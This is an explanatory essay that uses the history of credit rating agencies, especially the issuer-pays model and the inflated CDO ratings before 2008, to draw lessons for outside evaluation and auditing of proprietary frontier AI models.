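# What the oversight of credit rating agencies teaches about outside evaluation of proprietary frontier AI models

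## What do credit rating agencies and frontier AI evaluators do?

A credit rating agency is a company that judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts and publishes the judgment as a letter grade. A frontier AI evaluator is an organization that tests the most capable AI models, or checks what the companies behind them claim, and reports what it finds. Both are assessors, meaning outside bodies that judge a client, and the public never sees their clients' most important records. Rating agencies have done this work for more than a century, but AI evaluators have existed for only a few years, and governments and AI companies are still deciding how much weight to give the evaluators' findings. The history of rating agencies shows what can happen when many people rely on a private judgment of a secretive client. For example, the agencies gave top grades to mortgage bonds that collapsed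 in 2007 and 2008.

### Credit ratings

A company or government can borrow from many lenders at once by selling bonds, which are promises to pay interest and return the money on set dates. Buyers mainly worry that the seller, called the issuer, will default, meaning fail to pay, and few have time to study every issuer themselves. A credit rating is an agency's estimate of the risk of default. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the agencies that register with it, and its bulletin for investors, *The ABCs of Credit Ratings*, gives a typical scale that runs from AAA at the top through AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC, CC and C to D for default. The letters mostly rank bonds against one another. An agency expects AA bonds to default less often than BBB bonds but doesn't promise a particular rate for either. Debt rated BBB- or above is "investment grade", and anything lower is "speculative".

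A credit rating covers only credit risk, so a AAA bond can still lose value when interest rates rise. The SEC also warns that AAA instruments sometimes default. Agencies base their ratings on quantitative models and past financial results, as well as analysts' opinions of an issuer's business and management.

Investors consult ratings when deciding what to buy and how much interest to demand. Issuers want high ratings because they usually make borrowing cheaper. Regulators came to depend on ratings too. Lawrence J. White, a New York University economist, traced that dependence to 1936 in testimony to a US Senate committee (*Statement of Lawrence J. White*, 2009). That year, US bank regulators barred banks from holding bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative. State insurance regulators and federal pension regulators later wrote similar rules. According to White, such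 rules gave a handful of private opinions "the force of law". Giving legal effect to an assessor's verdict in this way is called regulatory reliance.

In 1975, the SEC increased regulators' reliance on ratings by tying the minimum capital of securities firms to the ratings of the bonds they held. It feared that a bogus agency might sell AAA grades to anyone who paid, so it counted only ratings from agencies with a new label, "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" (NRSRO). It immediately gave the label to Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, and other financial regulators soon adopted the label too.

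### Why issuers came to pay

John Moody published the first public bond ratings, mostly of railroad bonds, in 1909. For about sixty years, he and his rivals sold their ratings to investors in printed manuals. The agencies then switched to the issuer-pays model, in which a bond's issuer pays to have it rated. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) dates the switch to 1970 at Moody's and July 1974 at S&P.

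Nobody has established exactly why the agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers. The most familiar explanation is that photocopiers let investors cheaply copy a friend's manual, which gave the agencies reason to fear for their sales. White lists this with three others. The bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 frightened the bond market and may have made issuers willing to pay for reassurance, although White notes that it should have made investors readier to pay as well. The agencies may also have realized, belatedly, that financial regulation had made their grades indispensable to issuers. The dates only partly fit this explanation, because the NRSRO label came after both switches and cannot have prompted them, while the bank rule was by then more than thirty years old. White's last explanation is that information businesses can often charge either side of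 their market, as newspapers charge readers, advertisers or both, and which side pays can be quite arbitrary.

Another common explanation for the switch to issuer-pays is that an issuer with a contract can share facts with the agency that it would not publish. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), a study of the Moody's and S&P switches, argues that explicit contracts should improve the flow of nonpublic information. This argument concerns the switch's effect and doesn't show that the agencies intended it. It still matters for AI, because the payment that gives an assessor a reason to favor its client may also help the assessor get the client's private information. White recognizes the danger of favoritism but notes that issuer-pays ran for three decades before serious trouble came.

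### Frontier models and what their developers keep secret

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from mid-2026, is an example. The company that trains the model, its developer, runs enormous amounts of data through a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output is good. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, but the developers of the most capable models mostly do not. Their customers send requests to a model on the developer's servers and receive its output.

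Besides the weights, developers withhold their training data, training methods and the amount of computing power they use. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* adds to this list records that an auditor might need: internal test results, incident reports and the transcripts of "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold information about their models. A training recipe is a trade secret that would help a rival catch up. A thief who copies the weights gets an extremely expensive product for nothing and can then train away its safeguards. A full account of how a model could help someone build a weapon, or of how to get past its filters, would help people who want to misuse it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites both commercial sensitivity and malicious actors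 as reasons why the company cannot publish everything that bears on its safety work. But outsiders cannot tell whether a page was withheld for one of these reasons or to hide bad news.

### Evaluations, audits and the bodies that carry them out

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks through an API, an interface that lets outside programs send requests to a model. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed, but it still misread some nuanced instructions. The tasks were too easy to show the limits of the model's abilities. METR concluded that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but METR had to rely on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic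 to reach that conclusion.

An audit checks a developer's claims, safeguards or conduct against stated criteria. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) comes much closer to an audit. Anthropic had published its own assessment of the risk from AI that automates AI research, and METR compared it with a private version of the report and a large body of nonpublic data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A capability test alone could hardly have settled whether they had, because that depends on what the company had set as its threshold and what it knew at the time.

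People in the field use "audit" and "evaluation" loosely, and Krywko reports that no standard yet exists for a rigorous AI audit. A credit rating is closer to an evaluation, because the agency forecasts how a borrower will perform and doesn't certify that the borrower has followed any rules.

Frontier AI evaluators can be roughly divided into nonprofits, government institutes and commercial firms. METR is the best-known nonprofit. According to Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, and in October 2026 Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government institutes. Both began as "AI Safety Institutes", and in late 2024 they jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

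The consulting company Accenture is a recent commercial entrant. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a plan for staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to test models and safeguards from inside the developer. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. The field is also small. Curi found that some White House officials and AI executives regard the existing evaluation groups as too close to the leading developers, and an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR.

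### The comparison and who has drawn it

Credit rating agencies and frontier AI evaluators both assess clients that know far more than the public does. The assessor sees part of what the client knows, and third parties, who see less than the assessor, act on its verdict. For a bond, the client is the issuer, and the third parties are investors and the regulators who write ratings into their rules. For a frontier model, the client is the developer, and the third parties may be customers, governments or the public.

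METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. Anthropic had the right to redact nonpublic information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and tell readers where they relied on evidence missing from the report. Readers of the report are better informed than someone who sees only an AAA credit rating, but they have to take METR's word on the redacted points. How far they can rely on such a verdict depends on what the assessor saw and whether it would have reported bad news.

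*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes that governments set the safety outcomes AI companies must achieve, license private regulators, and require each company to hire one. The private regulators would compete for clients. The paper explicitly compares them with rating agencies, which it treats as a "cautionary tale" because they look like an obvious precedent for such a system failing. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic; Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who also had a post at OpenAI.

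Clark and Hadfield blame the rating agencies' failures on a lack of government oversight. The SEC gave a few agencies a privileged position without directly supervising their work, and under those conditions private regulators may compete by lowering their standards. Clark and Hadfield therefore conclude that the government body in charge needs a proper budget and must be able to resist capture by the industry. They also want active protection of competition, because Moody's and S&P dominate their market. And a regulator must be able to carry out a threat to punish an assessor, which is hard once so many laws refer to the assessor's verdicts that removing it would disrupt them all.

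This is one industry's history, and it can be read another way. White, writing only about finance, thought closer supervision would freeze the agencies' methods and keep out newcomers. He wanted regulators to stop giving ratings legal force and make banks justify their own bond holdings. In both accounts, legal reliance on ratings made the agencies hard to do without, but the proposed remedies differ. For AI, much therefore depends on whether an evaluator's verdict has legal force at all.

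*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares who conducts audits, a term it uses to include evaluations, in nine oversight regimes. Most are American, and they include aviation, radio devices, medical software and the monitoring of risk in financial securities. Public bodies were more involved where information was sensitive, claims were costly to verify, risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. For instance, government officials take part at every stage of aircraft certification, while private bodies collect and judge the security evidence on radio devices.

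Advanced AI scores high on those measures, so Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that require access to some or all of a model's internals. Private assessors under public oversight could handle audits of governance and security, as well as tests that need only a model's inputs and outputs. A jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU might need hundreds of public staff. The study shows where governments have chosen to do the checking themselves, but not whether they were right to, because it did not measure how well any of the nine regimes works.

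The comparison has three limits. A bond pays or defaults, so anyone can later count how often each grade failed, but there is no comparable tally for judgments that a model is safe enough to release. AI also changes much faster than corporate borrowing, and Krywko describes systems evolving faster than the methods for testing them. Finally, a bondholder chose to buy the bond and has a contract with the issuer, while someone harmed by an AI failure may never have dealt with the developer. Stein and colleagues write of costs that fall on "unconsenting third parties".

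## What went wrong with credit ratings before 2008?

The mortgage bonds that collapsed in 2007 and 2008 were structured securities, bonds backed by a pool of loans or other bonds and sold in layers that bear losses in a fixed order. An analyst rating one company's bonds can mostly ignore whether other companies will default too, but the rating of a structured security depends heavily on how many borrowers will default at the same time. The agencies had little historical data for estimating this for risky home loans, and their estimates were badly wrong. Investigators and academics later found that at least one agency had also departed from its own standards, and that the agencies had accepted the loan data without checking it.

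### From home loans to AAA bonds

A mortgage-backed security begins with a lender that makes home loans and sells them. An investment bank, called the arranger, gathers thousands of these loans in a legal vehicle that exists only to hold them. The vehicle sells bonds to raise money for the loans and pays the bondholders from the homeowners' monthly payments. Many of the loans were subprime, meaning the borrowers fell below the credit standards of government-sponsored buyers such as Fannie Mae. Lenders made about $600 billion of subprime loans in 2006, up from $97 billion ten years earlier, according to *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009).

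If every bondholder had an equal claim on the pool, each bond would be about as risky as the average loan. The vehicle therefore sells its bonds in layers, called tranches. The junior layer takes the first losses. The mezzanine layer loses money only after the junior layer is wiped out, and the senior layer only after the mezzanine layer is too.

The agency must decide how much protection the senior layer needs to be rated AAA. It uses data on the loans, such as each borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the price of the house, to estimate how many borrowers would default in bad times and how much their houses would sell for. Suppose it concludes that an AAA layer must survive losses of 20% of the pool. The lower layers must then make up at least 20% of the bonds, so the arranger can sell at most 80% as AAA.

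A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) repeats the process with bonds in place of loans. The lower layers of mortgage-backed securities were hard to sell, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis, found that CDOs transformed the mortgage market by creating a new source of demand for them. An arranger bought these layers from many different mortgage securities, pooled them and sold a new set of layers, most of them rated AAA. The agencies rated CDOs roughly as follows, according to Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*:

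1. The agency gives each bond in the pool a probability of default and estimates how much its holders would recover after one.
2. It assumes a correlation, a number for how strongly the bonds tend to default together.
3. Its software simulates the pool's future thousands of times and records the loss each time.
4. The agency has a standard for how often an AAA bond may fail. Fitch's was 0.08% over seven years. From the simulated losses, the agency finds the loss rate that the pool would exceed no more often than that. Say it is 30%.
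5. The arranger simulates the CDO's cash flows to find the largest loss that the top layer could survive while still paying in full and on time. If the answer is 30.72%, the layer passes and can have its AAA.

The loss rate in the fourth step also limits the size of the AAA layer. If the rate is 30%, then under its model the agency can rate at most 70% of the deal AAA.

The arranger worked backward from the ratings it wanted. A CDO's prospectus typically made the sale conditional on minimum ratings, and an arranger could test a deal on the agencies' own software before asking for a rating. If the deal fell short, the arranger could resize the layers. An AAA rating was valuable because international rules let banks hold half as much capital against AAA securities as against other investment-grade ones. By Fitch's count, about 60% of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with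 less than 1% of corporate bond issues.

### How a small error spoils a safe rating

Take two bonds that each pay $1 or nothing, and give each a 10% chance of default. Pool them and sell two layers that promise $1 each. The junior layer fails if either bond defaults, and the senior layer fails only if both do. If p is each bond's chance of default and ρ is the correlation between their defaults, the senior layer's chance of failing is

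P(both default) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

The first term, p², is the chance that two unrelated bonds both default. The second term comes from the definition of correlation. If a default counts as 1 and a payment as 0, each bond's outcome has a variance of p(1 − p), and ρ is the amount by which P(both default) exceeds p², divided by that variance.

If the 10% is the chance of default over ten years, both bonds would rate BB+, one step below investment grade, based on Fitch's historical default rates for corporate bonds, which Coval and colleagues reprint. The senior layer could earn anything from AA- to BB+.

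| Correlation (ρ) | Senior layer fails | Senior layer's grade on Fitch's scale | Junior layer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | AA- | 19% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | BBB+ | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | BBB- | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | BB+ | 10% |

The two layers' chances of failing add up to 20% in every row, so correlation changes only how the risk is split between them. An analyst who assumes no correlation when the true figure is 0.2 gives the senior layer a grade four steps too high, even with a perfect estimate of each bond's own risk. Errors in p matter too. If each bond really has a 20% chance of default, and the defaults are unrelated, the senior layer's risk is 4%, not 1%.

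An arranger can also repeat this process with junior layers. Suppose it pools two junior layers from separate two-bond pools, each of which fails 19% of the time. A new senior layer fails only if both do, which happens 3.6% of the time if all the bonds are unrelated. The new layer appears safer than the original bonds, even though it consists entirely of claims that take the first losses on them. A CDO built from the layers of other CDOs is called a CDO-squared. A CDO built from the layers of mortgage securities has much the same structure, because its inputs have already been layered once.

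Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each to test the effect of errors on a more realistic scale. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting over five years, and holders would recover half the value of a defaulted bond. The correlation between bonds was 0.2 within a pool and zero across pools. In each pool, the junior layer took the first 6% of losses, the mezzanine layer the next 6%, and the senior layer the rest. The senior layer, 88% of the deal, earned a AAA rating, and the mezzanine layer barely made investment grade. They then pooled the 40 mezzanine layers and divided that pool the same way. This time both the mezzanine and senior layers earned AAA, so 94% of a pool of barely investment-grade claims had the top rating.

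Next they raised the assumed chance of default from 5% to 7.5%. The underlying bonds still rated in the BB range, but the mezzanine layer of the CDO-squared fell from AAA to the BBB range. At 10%, that layer lost half its expected value and dropped off the rating scale. With the chance of default back at 5%, raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.4 took the same layer from AAA to the B range.

The ordinary CDO held up much better. At a 10% chance of default, its senior layer lost its AAA rating but only 0.01% of its expected value. The second round of layering made the structure fragile, and this kind of layering was common by the end of the boom. According to Moody's, CDOs backed by other structured assets grew from 2.6% of securitizations by value in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

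The simulation understated the risk in one respect, because it assumed no correlation between pools. Real mortgage pools held loans from the same regions and years, so a fall in house prices would hurt them all together. Fitch's model didn't allow for such a fall. On a conference call in March 2007, staff from the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch what drove its subprime ratings. Fitch named borrowers' credit scores and house prices that rose by a few percent a year, as they had for fifty years. When asked about a long decline of 1% to 2%, Fitch replied that the model would break down completely, and that with a 2% fall the damage might reach the AA or AAA layers.

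### The scale of the failure

Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities and $736 billion of CDOs, according to a 2010 staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. In its final report, in January 2011, the commission counted nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities that Moody's had rated AAA in those years. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. The commission concluded that the rating agencies' failures were "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction".

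The 83% would include a bond that slipped only from AAA to AA, and a downgraded bond has not necessarily defaulted. But most of the downgrades were much steeper. After a two-year investigation of the crisis, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) that Moody's and S&P cut the vast majority of their AAA ratings on these products to junk (below investment grade). The cuts came in waves starting in July 2007. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded, or warned that it might downgrade, more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs.

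Prices fell just as far. An index of twenty BBB-rated layers of subprime securities, the kind that went into CDOs, fell from above 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008. *Lemons and CDOs* (2012) cites an estimate by Cordell and colleagues that 727 CDOs backed by such securities, with a face value of $641 billion, would lose $420 billion. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) links 64% of all downgrades of structured securities in 2007 and 2008 to home loans.

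The agencies blamed the housing market. Nicolas Weill, who ran Moody's monitoring of mortgage securities in 2007, told the commission that early that year the company still believed the securities had enough protection against losses (*Testimony of Nicolas Weill*, 2010). According to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis*, one agency responded to the Senate report by saying that the downgrades reflected the housing collapse and did not cause it. That is a fair point about the downgrades, but it doesn't excuse the original ratings, which the agencies had given as though house prices could hardly fall.

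### What investigators found in the agencies' files

In July 2008, the SEC published the results of its staff's examinations of Moody's, S&P and Fitch. The agencies had struggled with the growing number and complexity of mortgage securities and CDOs since 2002, and none had comprehensive written procedures for rating them. They did not always record why a rating committee had departed from a model's output, so later reviewers could not tell whether the decision reflected good judgment or a favor. They also did not verify the loan data that arrangers gave them, though no rule required them to and they said publicly that they didn't.

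The SEC staff also found that the agencies managed conflicts of interest poorly. Their policies were meant to keep analysts out of talks about fees but still let some key participants in the rating process take part. Analysts and managers generally understood how their decisions affected profits. In an April 2007 email, an analyst at one agency complained that its model missed half of a deal's risk, adding that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". A few months earlier, a manager in the same agency's CDO group had written of hoping to be wealthy and retired before "this house of cards falters".

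Emails like these are weak evidence of how often the agencies gave in to clients, because the staff had gone through more than two million emails and found few damning ones. S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that the SEC had found no evidence that S&P compromised its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang, who were critical of the agencies' CDO ratings, thought he seemed to have described the SEC's findings correctly.

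The Senate investigation's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, was harsher, concluding that the models Moody's and S&P used lacked the data to predict how high-risk mortgages would perform, and that both companies had assigned too few people to the work despite record profits. Gary Witt, a former managing director at Moody's, told the investigators that he did not think Moody's was getting its ratings of mortgage-backed CDOs wrong in 2005, but he did think it was "not allocating nearly enough resources to get the ratings right".

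The rating agencies had ample money. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the subcommittee, said in a 2010 statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the three agencies' combined revenue had grown from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex products.

The Senate report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, is also the best evidence that ignorance explains only part of the failure. Analysts at both companies knew about lax lending, mortgage fraud and unsustainable house prices. The report dates the companies' first public warnings about the mortgage market to 2003, yet they kept issuing inflated ratings until July 2007. By 2006 both had revised their models for mortgage securities, but did not apply the new versions to securities they had already rated. An older bond could therefore carry a rating that the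 agency's current model would no longer have supported.

### How far one agency departed from its model

The official inquiries established that analysts departed from their models, but not how often or by how much. Griffin and Tang (2012) measured the departures at one of the three big agencies, which they do not name. They obtained the agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, including the inputs to its model, the model's output and the ratings investors saw. The detailed figures here come from the 2009 working paper.

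Griffin and Tang first rebuilt the model's output with a standard simulation. It gives every asset in a pool a random number, correlated with the others, and counts the asset as a default if its number falls below a cutoff set by its probability of default. They used the agency's own averages for asset quality, maturity and correlation, and assumed that holders would recover 40% after a default. For one pool of 210 assets with an average grade of B+, 10,000 runs implied that the AAA layer had to survive losses of 46.5%, so at most 53.5% of the deal could be AAA.

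Across the sample, the simple simulation justified an AAA rating for 58% of a typical deal, compared with 63% for the agency's model, and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.82. The agency's model was therefore fairly conventional. The comparison couldn't show whether the inputs were right, because both models used the same ones.

On average, the agency rated 75.5% of a CDO AAA, 12.1 percentage points more than its model allowed. Griffin and Tang call this difference the adjustment. It was positive for 84% of the CDOs and averaged 18.2 points in 2007. The adjustment was largest for the deals that did worst in the model. In the bottom fifth, the model allowed 42.6% and the agency added 26.8 points. In the top fifth, the agency added almost nothing. As a result, very different pools ended up with AAA layers of similar size.

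A rating committee might reasonably make such adjustments to give credit for an experienced manager, an insurance policy or a cash reserve. Griffin and Tang found that these factors explained almost none of the variation in the adjustments. They also checked whether the arrangers' cash-flow tests, available for 408 of the deals, had justified the larger layers, and found the opposite of the relationship this explanation would predict. The paper acknowledges that an unmeasured factor might still account for some of the adjustments.

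CDOs with larger adjustments suffered more severe downgrades by July 2009, the opposite of what should have happened if the adjustments had reflected real strengths. This pattern held even after Griffin and Tang controlled for the type of CDO and the year it was issued. Their estimates imply that an extra 10 points of adjustment raised the odds of a more severe downgrade by very roughly 20% to 40%, depending on what else they controlled for.

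Griffin and Tang found that the agency also departed from its published default standards. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the standard for AA. Around the start of that month, the agency began applying its AAA standard to new deals, with no announcement that Griffin and Tang could find, but it kept using the looser standard in follow-up reports on older deals. Without the two departures, the average AAA layer would have been rated BBB. Griffin and Tang estimated the resulting overvaluation of the 916 CDOs at about $86 billion.

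### Three causes and how much each explains

Poor data and models, discretion used in the client's favor, and too little checking of loan data all contributed to the failure. Griffin and Tang's data allow a rough comparison of the first two, because the size of the adjustments varied with what the CDOs held.

| What the CDO held | Number of CDOs | Average adjustment (percentage points) | AAA layers downgraded by mid-2009 |
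|---|---|---|---|
| Asset-backed securities, mostly mortgages | 373 | 8.1 | 78.6% |
| Layers of other CDOs | 54 | 14.7 | 63.0% |
| Corporate loans | 393 | 16.0 | 30.0% |
| Bonds | 96 | 10.4 | 24.0% |

The mortgage CDOs received the smallest upward adjustments to the model's results, yet they lost their top grades most often. Those adjustments therefore can't explain why the disaster centered on mortgages. The assumptions about home loans are a much more likely explanation. The comparison is imperfect, because large-scale downgrades of the corporate-loan CDOs had begun only in April 2009 and were still under way. But the severity of the downgrades also suggests that the assumptions were at fault. By July 2009, 35% of all the original AAA ratings in the sample had dropped to CC or D. A BBB rating would have been a much better warning than an AAA, but even BBB bonds should rarely fall that far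 within a few years.

Benmelech and Dlugosz also attribute the failure of the ratings mainly to the agencies' models, which they say did not account for defaults happening together when the whole economy weakens. They describe their evidence for this as anecdotal.

The agencies' assumptions were poor given what people could know at the time. Fitch's model did not produce sensible results for a slight fall in house prices, and Moody's and S&P had themselves been warning about the mortgage market for years. The CDO failures alone don't rule out bad luck, since a forecaster who correctly gives a crash a 1% chance will still look wrong if it happens. Thousands of CDOs depended on the same housing market, so their failures are closer to one bad draw than to thousands of independent mistakes.

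Analysts' discretion also inflated ratings, and Griffin and Tang's estimate is the best measure of how much it inflated them at issue. They could not observe why analysts made the adjustments, but *Rating Shopping or Catering?* links upward adjustments to cases where a competing agency's assumptions were more lenient, which suggests commercial pressure. Both studies concern CDOs, so neither measures how much discretion inflated the ratings of the underlying mortgage securities.

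No one knows how much of the blame belongs to unchecked loan data. To estimate it, someone would have to correct the false entries in the original loan files and rate the securities again. Griffin and Tang took the agency's inputs as given. The inquiries established that the agencies didn't check the files, but didn't work out how checking would have changed the ratings. The causes also overlap. An overstated income on a loan application lowers the risk the model calculates, and an analyst who then enlarges the AAA layer adds a second error.

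All three causes have counterparts in AI evaluation. A poor rating model is like a set of tests that misses part of what an AI model can do, as METR's tasks did with Claude Mythos 5. An evaluator can use its discretion in a developer's favor when a result is borderline, for instance by deciding that a model has not quite crossed a warning threshold. And an evaluator that accepts a developer's internal test results without tracing any to the raw records is relying on unverified data, as the agencies did with home loans.

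## Does publishing the method let outsiders check the verdict?

Publishing a method lets outsiders check an assessor's reasoning, but usually not its verdict on a particular client. An investor in 2006 could read how an agency rated CDOs and dispute its assumptions. To check a particular AAA rating, the investor would also have needed the data on the underlying loans and a record of any departures from the model, and the agencies published neither. AI evaluators face a further problem, because a developer can train a model to pass a test once the questions are public.

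### Four things an assessor can publish

People who call for open methods may have any of four things in mind.

| What the assessor publishes | Example from credit ratings | Example from AI evaluation | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| General method | A description of how the agency rates CDOs | A description of what the tests measure and which results would count as dangerous | Whether the reasoning and assumptions are plausible |
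| Working model | The simulation software and its settings | The test questions, scoring code, prompts and tools | What the method yields for any inputs the outsider tries |
| Inputs to one verdict | The loan data and the terms of the deal | The AI model's answers, the test settings and any internal records the evaluator used | Whether this verdict follows from the method |
| Past verdicts | Every rating and later change | An archive of earlier reports | How earlier judgments turned out |

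An outsider can repeat an entire assessment with the working model and the inputs, but not with the general method alone. For example, if an agency writes that it considers the experience of a CDO's manager, almost any grade could be consistent with that.

Outsiders can identify a bad assessor from its past verdicts without knowing how it works. If a tenth of the bonds an agency rated AAA default, investors can tell that the ratings were poor without seeing the agency's software. But few verdicts on AI models are ever confirmed or refuted so clearly, so anyone checking an AI evaluator depends more on the method, the tests and the inputs.

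### What the law makes rating agencies disclose

In the US, agencies describe their general methods on Form NRSRO, which they file to register with the SEC. The SEC introduced the form in its rules *Oversight of Credit Rating Agencies Registered as Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (Federal Register, 2007). The description must be detailed enough for users to understand the process, including the agency's sources of information, its models and how its rating committees vote. The agency doesn't have to publish the models themselves.

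SEC Rule 17g-7 requires a rating agency to publish a form with 15 numbered items each time it issues or changes a rating, or affirms one after a review (current text in eCFR, *Disclosure requirements*). The form identifies the version of the method and its main assumptions, including the assumed correlation of defaults if the bond is a structured security. The agency must also disclose who paid for the rating, whether the payer bought other services, and any limits on its access to documents that would have improved the rating. The person responsible for the rating must sign a statement that no other business activity influenced it.

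Perhaps the most useful item covers the five assumptions that would affect the rating most if they proved wrong, with examples of the effect. Under this rule, Fitch would presumably have had to publish the assumption about rising house prices that investors learned of on a conference call in 2007. But the agency chooses the five itself and might leave out one it had never thought to question.

Rule 17g-7 also requires agencies to post their rating histories online, free and in a machine-readable format. The SEC said in its *PRA Rule 17g-7 Supporting Statement* (2018) that investors could use the histories to evaluate how an agency's ratings had performed. An agency can wait up to 12 months before adding a rating that the issuer paid for, and up to 24 months for other ratings. The histories therefore help investors judge an agency, but are often too old to help them decide what to buy.

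Rule 17g-8 requires an agency to have policies ensuring that it promptly announces material changes to its methods, with the reasons and the likely effect on existing ratings. The policies must also ensure that it announces significant errors and applies changed methods consistently to old and new ratings. Before the crisis, one agency had apparently tightened its AAA standard without announcing it, and Moody's and S&P had not updated older mortgage ratings that were based on outdated models.

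The EU's 2009 regulation on rating agencies, strengthened in 2013, goes further in places. An agency that plans a material change to its methods must publish the proposal and allow a month for comments. After the change, it has six months to review the affected ratings. It must also report errors in its methods to the European Securities and Markets Authority, which supervises rating agencies and keeps a public database of past ratings. The regulation requires agencies to publish their "models", but this may not include the software, because according to the preamble the disclosure should not reveal sensitive business information.

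Neither the US nor the EU makes the inputs to a rating public. The form under Rule 17g-7 describes only the types of data, so a reader may learn that the agency relied on borrowers' credit scores without seeing any scores. Issuers may also show the agency unpublished forecasts or merger plans, and would probably stop if the agency had to publish them. A separate SEC rule lets other registered agencies, but not investors, see some of an arranger's data.

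The public also can't see most departures from the model. If a model plays a substantial part in rating a structured security, SEC Rule 17g-2 requires the agency to record the reason for any material difference between its final rating and the model's. SEC examiners can read that record, but investors can't.

### How arrangers used the agencies' models

*The alchemy of CDO credit ratings* (2009) reports that before the crisis, S&P gave arrangers much more than a general description: it gave them its CDO Evaluator software for free. Benmelech and Dlugosz studied 531 CDOs issued between 2000 and September 2007 and backed mainly by corporate loans. Working by hand from S&P's analyst reports, they compared the ratings of 3,912 layers with the quality of the loans behind them.

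About 71% of the securities by value had an AAA rating, while the loans had an average rating of B+, well below investment grade. The deals also had similar structures. The median AAA layer made up 73% of its deal, and half of the AAA layers fell between 68% and 75%. Nearly two-thirds of the deals used one of four combinations of rated layers, and the choice had no apparent connection to the quality of the loans.

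The software made it easy to design a deal around a rating. Its "excess collateral" output showed what percentage of the pool an arranger could remove and still have just enough support for a given grade, or how much to add if the deal fell short.

Benmelech and Dlugosz only "speculate" that the rating model made the deals so uniform, and they suggest that investors may also have preferred familiar structures because they take less time to analyze. Their figures don't show that arrangers always gave layers only the minimum protection their ratings required. The median AAA layer had to survive defaults on 40.6% of the pool to earn its rating, but could survive 48.5% in the arrangers' own simulations. An arranger who cared only about the size of the AAA layer would have made it larger. Another agency's stricter test, or demands from investors, might explain the extra protection. The margin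 was smaller for the median BBB layer, which needed to survive 26.2% and could survive 28.2%.

Knowing the model could also help an arranger choose which loans to buy. S&P's model set a loan's chance of default from its asset class, rating and maturity, so two corporate loans with the same rating and maturity got the same estimate. Suppose that estimate was 20% for every B+ loan, when half had a 15% chance of default and half had 25%. The estimate would be right for a random pool. But riskier loans usually pay more interest, so an arranger who bought the best-paying B+ loans could end up with only those that had a 25% chance of default. The model would allow the same AAA layer for this pool as for a random one, so its errors would consistently favor the client instead of averaging out.

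Benmelech and Dlugosz did not test whether arrangers chose loans this way. Their sample also contains no mortgage CDOs, which did far worse in the crisis. Their study therefore shows that arrangers had the means to design deals around the model, but not how much damage this did. Their companion paper, *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), adds that uniformity made any mistake in the model more damaging, because issuers repeated it in every deal they built with the model.

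### The case for open methods

Secrecy would not have solved this problem, because clients learn a method by using it. An arranger who submits dozens of deals soon learns what passes. Investors and academics don't submit deals, so keeping the method secret mainly hides it from them.

Outsiders can do a lot with a published method. S&P's technical document from December 2005 gave the correlations in its model as 0.15 for two companies in the same sector and 0.05 for companies in different sectors. The previous version had used 0.30 and zero. Benmelech and Dlugosz used S&P's published default rates and the loss figures in its reports to partly reconstruct how the agency expected a typical pool of loans to perform. S&P had in effect estimated at most a 0.14% chance that more than 41% of the pool would default. A skeptic can test an estimate like that against past recessions, but can do much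 less with an AAA rating alone.

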